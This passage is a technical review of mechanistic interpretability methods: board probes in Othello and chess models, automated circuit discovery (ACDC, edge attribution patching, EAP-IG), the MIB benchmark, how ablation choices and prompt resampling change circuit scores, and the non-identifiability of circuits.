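Linear probes could read the board in every game. In the mixtures with different rules, editing one game's board with directions from the other game's probes worked nearly as well as using its own probes, so the model seems to use largely the same representation for both. For Iago, the directions matched only after a rotation. Their cosine similarity was then 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions. The representation therefore does not depend on which token stands for which square.

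The same sequence of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the model has to allow for both. Chawla and colleagues traced this ability to a small circuit. Counting layers from 1, the MLP in layer 4 writes information mainly about squares whose contents differ between the two games. Head 5 in layer 5 then passes this information on, and the MLP in that layer processes it further.

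To test the circuit, they looked at moves legal in only one of the two games. Without steering, 48 per cent of the probability on these moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and steering towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 1 per cent. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses this circuit to choose between the two sets of rules, but they do not show how the model computes the flips under either set.

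DelFlank differs so much from ordinary Othello that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expected only about 19 to be legal in both games after ten moves. On sequences legal in both, probes in layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77 per cent. The model apparently processes these sequences as ordinary Othello from an early layer, and a board that is almost never needed for prediction is much harder to decode. All the models were the same size, and the researchers used one random seed, so other networks may handle the conflict differently.

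### Chess

Earlier work on chess inspired Othello-GPT. Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves and found that the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy, as if they tracked the board. The researchers did not examine the models' internal representations. The later method of reading the board from activations seems to work for chess too. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen as evidence that chess-playing models have representations comparable to those in Othello-GPT.

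Chess may also provide a harder test of the heuristics explanation. The 2024 report on Othello-GPT suggests that the model is much larger than its task requires, which gives it room for many separate rules. A transformer of the same size can learn chess, whose tree of possible games is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as large. Such a model has less capacity for separate local rules, but being able to read the chess board from its activations would not be enough to show that it computes the board in a more general way.

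## Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues, and the researchers who later traced the docstring and greater-than circuits, ran a series of patching experiments, choosing each time which path to test next. Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work with an algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), and checked whether it could find the circuits already traced by hand.

### One step out of three

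Conmy and colleagues describe the earlier studies as a workflow with three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric for how well the model does the task.
2. Choose which units of the model serve as the nodes of the graph.
3. Patch the connections in the graph again and again, and remove those that the task does not need.

ACDC automates only step 3. Researchers still have to choose the task, the corrupted prompts and the units, then work out what the remaining components do.

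### The algorithm

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. To remove an edge, it feeds the later component the earlier one's output on the corrupted prompt and leaves the other edges unchanged. It measures the effect by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced graph's, averaged over the prompts.

1. Put the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
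2. Take the next node and temporarily remove one of its incoming edges.
3. Measure how much the KL divergence rises compared with the graph just before this removal.
4. If the rise is smaller than a chosen threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

If G is the full model, H the current graph and H′ the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

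D_KL(G‖H′) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

The table applies this to an invented graph of four nodes: the input, heads A and B, and the output. Head A feeds into head B, and the threshold is 0.10.

| Edge tested (all numbers invented) | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Delete |
| Input → output | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Delete |
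| A → B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Keep |
| Input → B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Delete |
| Input → A | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | Keep |

The chain from the input through A and B to the output remains. Its KL divergence is 0.12, which exceeds τ because τ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total. Many deletions with small effects can therefore add up to a noticeable loss.

The order of ACDC's tests can also affect which heads it keeps. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, as in the OR model described earlier, ACDC deletes the first one it tests because the other still produces that answer. It then keeps the second, which has become necessary. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two interchangeable heads, where ACDC found only one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are likely to cause the same problem.

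### What ACDC found in known circuits

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But the version of that circuit used for the comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

On the indirect object task, one ACDC run took eight minutes on a single GPU and found nine heads, all among the 26 in the 2022 circuit, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. This is unsurprising, because removing a head that works against the right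 answer improves the logit difference.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to circuit discovery. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that determines which components to corrupt, favoring masks that keep few components while preserving the model's predictions. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

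For a range of thresholds, the researchers calculated what share of the published circuit's edges each method found and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
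|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task's own | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | Task's own | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | Task's own | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC did best on all three tasks with KL divergence, but with the task's own metric it was worse than guessing on greater-than. The run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, so it shows what ACDC can find at one suitable threshold but is little evidence of how reliably ACDC would find an unknown circuit.

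The choice between corrupted activations and zeros matters as much as the metric. Using zeros lowered ACDC's score on the indirect object task from 0.869 to 0.539. But zeros worked better on two tiny transformers whose weights came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, compared with scores of 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. Researchers studying a new task have no known circuit to show which setting is better.

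Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights so that it could no longer do the induction task, which should leave no circuit to find. At least with zero ablation, both older methods could still find parts of the scrambled network that imitated the original model to some extent. The researchers took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

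They conclude that ACDC and subnetwork probing "recover most of the compositional circuit", but that neither fully automates even step 3. They claim full recovery only for the toy models with zero ablation. Later summaries tend to omit these limits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe ACDC as a tool for "systematically identifying internal circuits", and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes it as reconstructing the causal graph. Readers could take these descriptions to mean that ACDC finds complete circuits, but it did not do so in GPT-2 small.

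ACDC has been more useful as a source of hypotheses. Mathwin and colleagues applied it in 2023 to prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small completes with "he". The resulting graph suggested that the model gathers information about the name at the word "is", and that MLP 7 is important there. The researchers then found that attention patterns in the intact model fit this route, with heads 4.3 and 6.0 attending to the name and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attending to "is".

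### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

ACDC tests each edge once, and each test needs a separate forward pass. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the search is slow in a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, overstate this when they say that the compute required grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

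Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge that carries the activation e, the estimate is

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the task metric and the gradient ∂L/∂e comes from the clean run. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keeps as many from the top as the researcher wants.

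The formula assumes the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean and the corrupted activation. Suppose L rises one-for-one with e until e reaches 1, then stays flat. If e is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L by 1. But the gradient at e = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP cannot use KL divergence. The intact model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is zero.

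EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tested, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP's success was surprising because it is a poor approximation of the patching experiments that ACDC runs. On the docstring task, its estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured patching effects. The researchers recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

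Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e at m points

In the invented example, five evenly spaced points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, which averages to 0.4, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to the true −1. The original version of the method moves the whole prompt's input embeddings from corrupted to clean in steps. A later version moves the internal activations instead.

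More than two steps were enough for EAP-IG to find faithful circuits on the indirect-object, greater-than and gender-bias tasks. The researchers use five to be safe, which makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP. Like EAP, it estimates the real patching effects poorly, but the circuits it selects are faithful, so ranking the edges usefully evidently does not require measuring each effect accurately.

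Other methods learn which edges to keep. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a mask with one adjustable parameter per edge. This avoids EAP's reliance on a single gradient but takes longer. IBCircuit also trains a mask but needs no corrupted prompts.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly compares search methods without using published circuits as answer keys. Its tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, but GPT-2 small can be used only for indirect object identification because its accuracy on the other tasks is 10 per cent or less.

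Each method supplies circuits of several sizes. For a circuit C_k that contains a share k of the model's edges, faithfulness is

f(k) = (m(C_k) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark then uses two measures:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f across all sizes. It rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model.
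- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. It counts deviations in both directions, so 0 is best.

These measures separate two aims that earlier studies often mixed. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may score well on CPR because its logit difference is higher than the full model's, but CMD penalizes the excess.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. The table gives results for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer model with half a billion parameters. The combined method averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning.

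| Method | Cost | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | About 5 times EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Several times EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Combined | All of these and a training run | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

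Plain EAP does as well on CMD as the slower methods in GPT-2 small, but integrated gradients make a large difference in Qwen, which a comparison on GPT-2 small alone would not have shown. The combined method's CPR of 2.43 means that its circuits' logit difference, averaged over the sizes tested, was more than twice the model's. These circuits do the task well but match the model's behavior poorly at some sizes. The competition's results don't include a score for ACDC.

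The newest methods do not outperform the older ones in every setting. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and achieved some of the best CMD scores. On the multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, however, their method scored worse than the two versions of EAP-IG, with 0.45 against 0.13 and 0.14. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer thirteen search methods in one software package and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

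### Published circuits as answer keys

Measuring a method against a published circuit assumes the circuit is right. Conmy et al. and Syed et al. both warn that it may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. The comparison is also impossible for tasks nobody has explained yet, which are the ones automation is supposed to help with.

The reference circuits used to score the algorithms also depend on choices made by the researchers who compiled them. Wang and colleagues had described how classes of heads interact, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class with every head in the next, which contributed to a circuit of 1,041 edges. For the greater-than task, Conmy and colleagues left out most of the connections into the attention heads' queries because they would have made up more than half of the circuit. An algorithm's score can therefore rise or fall because of edges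 whose importance nobody has tested individually.

In the docstring task, scoring ACDC against the published circuit penalizes it for finding a better one. The published circuit has 37 edges and favours a wrong name on average. One ACDC run found a 98-edge circuit that favours the right name, with a logit difference of 0.32, and matches the model's predictions more closely (a KL divergence of 0.67, against 1.1 for the published circuit). At least 61 of the 98 edges count as errors because they are not in the published circuit. The extra edges could explain part of the improvement, but the ACDC circuit also beat a version with the eight published heads and all 464 connections between them.

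### Agents that recite the answer

Search algorithms return a graph but do not explain its components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can explain them. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a published circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments to test them using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and wrote a description. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions the agent's description matched.

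Across six published circuits, including those for indirect objects and greater-than, the agent's explanations were fairly close to the human ones, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results.

Some disagreements seem to come from errors in the reference answers used for grading. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the published account of the indirect object task calls head 2.6 a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, however, this head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still fit the task's own prompts, but an agent that tests the head on new prompts can lose points for noticing that it behaves differently there.

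Agreement with the answer key can be misleading too, because the language models were trained on text about the circuits. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect object circuit without giving it experimental results, it correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It also listed five heads as duplicate token heads, two of them incorrectly.

GPT-5 described the circuit from memory as "compact" and "largely attention-driven". It correctly identified 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a head that suppresses a name. Its mistakes included listing 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and crediting the discovery to Anthropic. GPT-5 was the judge, so both the system being tested and its judge had seen versions of the answer.

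To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance dropped sharply once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, which shows that the agent used its experiments, since an agent that merely recited the circuit from memory would do equally well with pure noise. At lower noise levels performance hardly changed, either because the agent filled gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. Guessing is another possible shortcut. Claude did not recognize a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one from a single example.

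Haklay and colleagues also tried an evaluation that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchanged the QK and OV matrices separately, then checked whether heads the agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than others. On the indirect-object task, the published classes scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. This evaluation can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of what they do is correct.

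### Models with known circuits

Another way to avoid unreliable reference circuits is to test methods on models with circuits that were deliberately built in. The Tracr models are the clearest case, since their circuits have only 10 and 15 edges and the compiler determines each one. Even so, Conmy and colleagues had to randomize the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs. Otherwise, components that depend only on position would have had the same values in the clean and corrupted runs, and the search would have missed them.

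Compiled models are a poor guide to trained ones, though. Zero ablation was perfect at finding the circuits in both Tracr models but close to chance at finding the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, so a researcher who chose an ablation method based on the compiled models would have chosen the wrong one for GPT-2 small.

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a set of models trained to implement circuits chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues used this approach to train a model with a known circuit for identifying indirect objects. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can calculate a discovery method's area under the ROC curve without relying on a circuit inferred from experiments.

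Arad and colleagues report that the activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 on this model, plain EAP 0.73, the input version of EAP-IG 0.71 and random choice 0.44. The two versions of EAP-IG differ clearly in how well they identify the edges of a known circuit, although they were almost equally faithful in GPT-2 small and Qwen. Plain EAP did slightly better here than the input version, although the input version was far more faithful in Qwen. A method can therefore select circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour without being the best at finding the edges responsible for it. One trained model is weak evidence for a ranking, and its circuit may be tidier than those that arise when a model learns from ordinary text.

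## How far a circuit depends on the way it is measured

Search algorithms are judged by how well they recover published circuits, but those circuits are themselves the results of experiments. Researchers who measured differently might have kept other components, so a circuit may be partly a product of the method. Miller and colleagues tested how much the method matters by rescoring published circuits with different kinds of ablation.

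### One circuit, many scores

To score a circuit, an experimenter has to make at least six decisions:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether a component can belong to the circuit at some token positions and not at others
- whether to destroy information in the clean run or restore it in the corrupted one
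- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including those of the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits, and found that no two made all six decisions in the same way.

Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and they distinguished between token positions. With this method, their circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Other procedures gave the same circuit different scores.

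| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate the percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |
| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |

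With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this procedure best fits the claim in the 2022 paper, which specified connections and positions as well as heads. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent.

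The docstring circuit scored much lower when the test took token positions into account, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions the circuit's description leaves out. In edge ablation, the circuit scored significantly higher when ablated activations were replaced with averages than when they were replaced with activations from other prompts.

The clearest example of how replacement values can affect a score is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation in the model with an average removed the right answer and left accuracy at about one third, the same as random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about another athlete reduced accuracy to zero, because that athlete always played a different sport and the activations supplied that wrong answer.

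### The ablation as part of the question

Miller and colleagues studied a tiny compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation preserves it because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out.

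When Miller and colleagues used answer keys that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other search methods perfectly recovered this circuit and that of another compiled model. ACDC had seemed to recover them imperfectly in an earlier test, which used corrupted activations but took its answer keys from the edges needed under zero ablation.

They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, and averages over similar prompts if they want to know only what determines which name it outputs.

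Some of the disagreement between scores is therefore harmless, because the experiments measure different quantities. But some choices in the table do not change the quantity being measured. Averaging over more prompts, for instance, estimates the same quantity more precisely, so if the score changes, the original score was partly an effect of the small sample.

### Stricter tests

A circuit can pass an ablation test even if the researchers have misunderstood what its components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests their explanation of the components. The experimenter replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a node is supposed to detect only whether a number is even, its activation on 8 should work as well as its activation on 4. The experimenter also replaces activations outside the circuit, which should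 not matter.

In the indirect object circuit, the method would replace the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on any prompt that gives the same signals about the repeated name. Wang and colleagues tested one step in a similar way, using outputs from prompts with longer openings, and found almost no change. A full test would have to replace outputs at every step at once.

Full scrubbing treats each path through the model separately, so it requires a lot of computation. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, and it can pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² (about 10¹⁷) paths across the model's 12 layers. Miller and colleagues left path-by-path tests out of their experiments. The original faithfulness scores for the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits also come from weaker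 tests, which check whether the chosen components are sufficient but not whether their descriptions are right.

Shi and colleagues' hypothesis test for equivalence, which the docstring circuit and the simplified greater-than circuit failed, is strict in another way because it counts how often a circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the full model on every prompt therefore fails as clearly as one that scores far below it, even though the first may contain the important edges.

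### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked whether the same search would find the same circuit again with different prompts, whereas a hypothesis test takes the circuit as given. They treated an edge's importance as varying between prompts, so any finite set of prompts gives only an estimate of its average importance.

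Search methods usually estimate each edge's importance from gradients, which adds errors. To separate these errors from real variation between prompts, the researchers patched every edge in GPT-2 small one at a time for the indirect object and greater-than tasks. This takes two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 64 million for 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean, but with estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean.

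Averages can still be precise despite variation of this size. If the prompts are independent and the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. But the search uses a threshold to decide which edges to keep, and many edges may lie so close to it that a small error changes whether they are kept.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 samples with replacement from each set of prompts and ran the circuit search on each sample. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean index over three tasks and three models was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of inputs. GPT-2 small was more stable than the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B,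 so the average understates its stability.

The index was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generators and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, though the second average is not strictly comparable because the paraphrasing experiment omitted one of the tasks. Resampling the original prompts with repeats gave the lowest index, perhaps because each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

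Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of integrated gradients found circuits with an index of only 0.086. One had 10 edges and the other 28, so they shared three. The index exaggerates the disagreement, since it could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. On the indirect object task, the circuits found in the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. Differences between circuits that explain so little are not evidence of whether good circuits would agree.

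### Noise in the method and differences between templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced part of this instability by changing how the search scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step:

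importance = Σ_k (∂M/∂a at step k) × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

where M is the task metric and a the activation. Suppose the activation rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps and by 0.2 in the second, while the gradient is 1 and then 0. EAP-IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, and CEAP gives 1.8. The researchers proved that CEAP ranks branches of a model that simply add together in the order of their true patching effects, which EAP-IG does not always do.

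CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. Some of the instability under resampling therefore came from the scoring method, not the models.

Circuits still differed between templates under better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges across groups. The indirect object and greater-than tasks also produced different circuits for different templates. This fits the earlier finding that circuits for indirect objects cluster by the order of the names.

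Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can appear in any number of templates. They also describe a practical risk, citing a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt but singular verbs when they patched it into the model's run on another.

The overlap alone does not fully support their conclusion, because two prompts can have different strongest edges even if one circuit would handle both. The greater-than circuit, for example, carried over well to reworded sentences about wars and prices, but less well to a list of numbers. Researchers have to test in each case how far a circuit carries over to new wording, and a circuit averaged over several templates may describe none of them well.

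Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme scores on single prompts to the formula for faithfulness, which divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000 per cent, although the two differ by only 0.99. In their data, the worst scores occurred mostly where the model's effect was close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

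Prompts with a logit difference near zero still matter because the model is close to making a mistake on them, and a small gap between circuit and model can change which name scores higher. The indirect object circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors, and dividing by a small number cannot explain that.

### Keeping only the stable edges

If borderline edges cause much of the instability, a search could leave them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any search method:

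1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability p, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep an edge only if the estimated probability of finding it, allowing for sampling error, is above a threshold τ.

The result comes with a guarantee. With 99.9 per cent confidence, a decision to include or exclude an edge would stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt and

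r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5.

The researchers applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits on the original prompts and tested the circuits on both those prompts and prompts from a shifted distribution. The table shows each method's highest accuracy and the share of the model's edges needed to reach it.

| Task and test prompts | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges, EAP-IG | Edges, certified |
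|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 12.9% |
| Indirect object, shifted | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 80% | 48.7% |
| Harder indirect object, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Harder indirect object, shifted | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 30% | 29.7% |
| Greater-than, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.0% |
| Greater-than, shifted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.8% |

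The greater-than results are the most encouraging, since about 1 per cent of the edges was enough on both sets of prompts. For indirect objects, the best certified circuit on shifted prompts contained nearly half the model, which is too much to be a compact explanation. The researchers also chose each circuit's size by its accuracy on the test prompts, so a circuit whose size was chosen in advance might do worse than the table shows.

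The certified circuit was more accurate than the full model on the harder task with shifted prompts. Anani and colleagues count this as a gain, but a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes is not a faithful account of how the model makes them. The guarantee also does not show that the selected edges form the actual mechanism, since a search method with a consistent bias would select the same wrong edges every time.

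### Similar scores, different components

Two circuits can both do well on faithfulness tests but share few components. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the 2022 circuit. EAP's top 15 included 60 per cent of these heads. The top 15 from contextual decomposition, which traces how much of each activation comes from a chosen source, included none.

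The circuits found by EAP and contextual decomposition had similar faithfulness scores. When everything outside the circuit was set to its value on a corrupted prompt, EAP scored 1.000 and contextual decomposition 0.894. When everything outside was set to zero, EAP scored 0.883 and contextual decomposition 1.000. These scores alone give no clear reason to prefer the circuit with the familiar heads.

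Twelve of the 15 components that contextual decomposition ranked highest were MLPs. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in their tests, so their circuit describes how heads move information about names when the MLPs work normally. The two circuits may therefore describe different parts of the same computation. The comparison used a single random seed, so the exact scores are less certain.

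Seth and colleagues also say that EAP and its variants find highly stable circuits when the prompts change, which appears to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' findings. The difference may be partly due to the unit of comparison. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs but about 32,000 edges, so a search over edges has many more borderline cases.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation of a model, as documentation under the EU's AI Act might require. Mahale varied seven choices at once, including the search method, ablation, metric and random seed. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it relies on most. Of 15,840 combinations of settings for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit.

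Two randomly chosen combinations of the seven choices led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 per cent of combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5 per cent, attributed it to late layers. The metric was the most influential choice, but even with it fixed, 59.4 per cent of pairs still led to different statements. The random seed made almost no difference.

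Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 edges. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is 0.001, so the reported median overlap of 4 per cent does not mean that the circuits contradict each other. The statements about early and late layers may also be compatible, because the 2022 circuit has heads throughout the model.

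The circuits were also more stable than random circuits of equal size, whose statements disagreed 42.3 per cent of the time. This advantage appeared at 10 to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more stable, but this is a side effect of how the program writes its statements. Random circuits of that size touch nearly every component, so they almost always produce the same statement even though their edges differ. The search methods evidently find something real about the model, but the circuit they return still depends heavily on the settings.

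### Two correct circuits for one function

More prompts and better estimates may not be enough to find the right circuit. In 2025, Méloux and a different group of colleagues argued that there may not be a single right one. Several incompatible circuits can meet all the usual criteria, and even unlimited data would not show which is correct. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

A small invented network illustrates the problem. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden units compute

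- h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

and its output is ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where anything above 0.25 counts as "yes". An experimenter can keep either the first two units or the last two and set the others to zero.

| a | b | Full network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
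| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits always give the network's answer, and removing any unit from either one causes mistakes. They share no hidden units. Units h₁ and h₂ count the ones and cancel the count if it reaches two, while h₃ and h₄ check whether either input exceeds the other. A search for the smallest faithful circuit could return either pair, and a tiny change in the scores could change which one it returns.

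The completeness test would show that each pair is only half of the mechanism, but it would not always decide between competing explanations. The matrix and coset explanations of networks trained on permutations concerned the same neurons, so finding missing parts could not show which explanation was correct.

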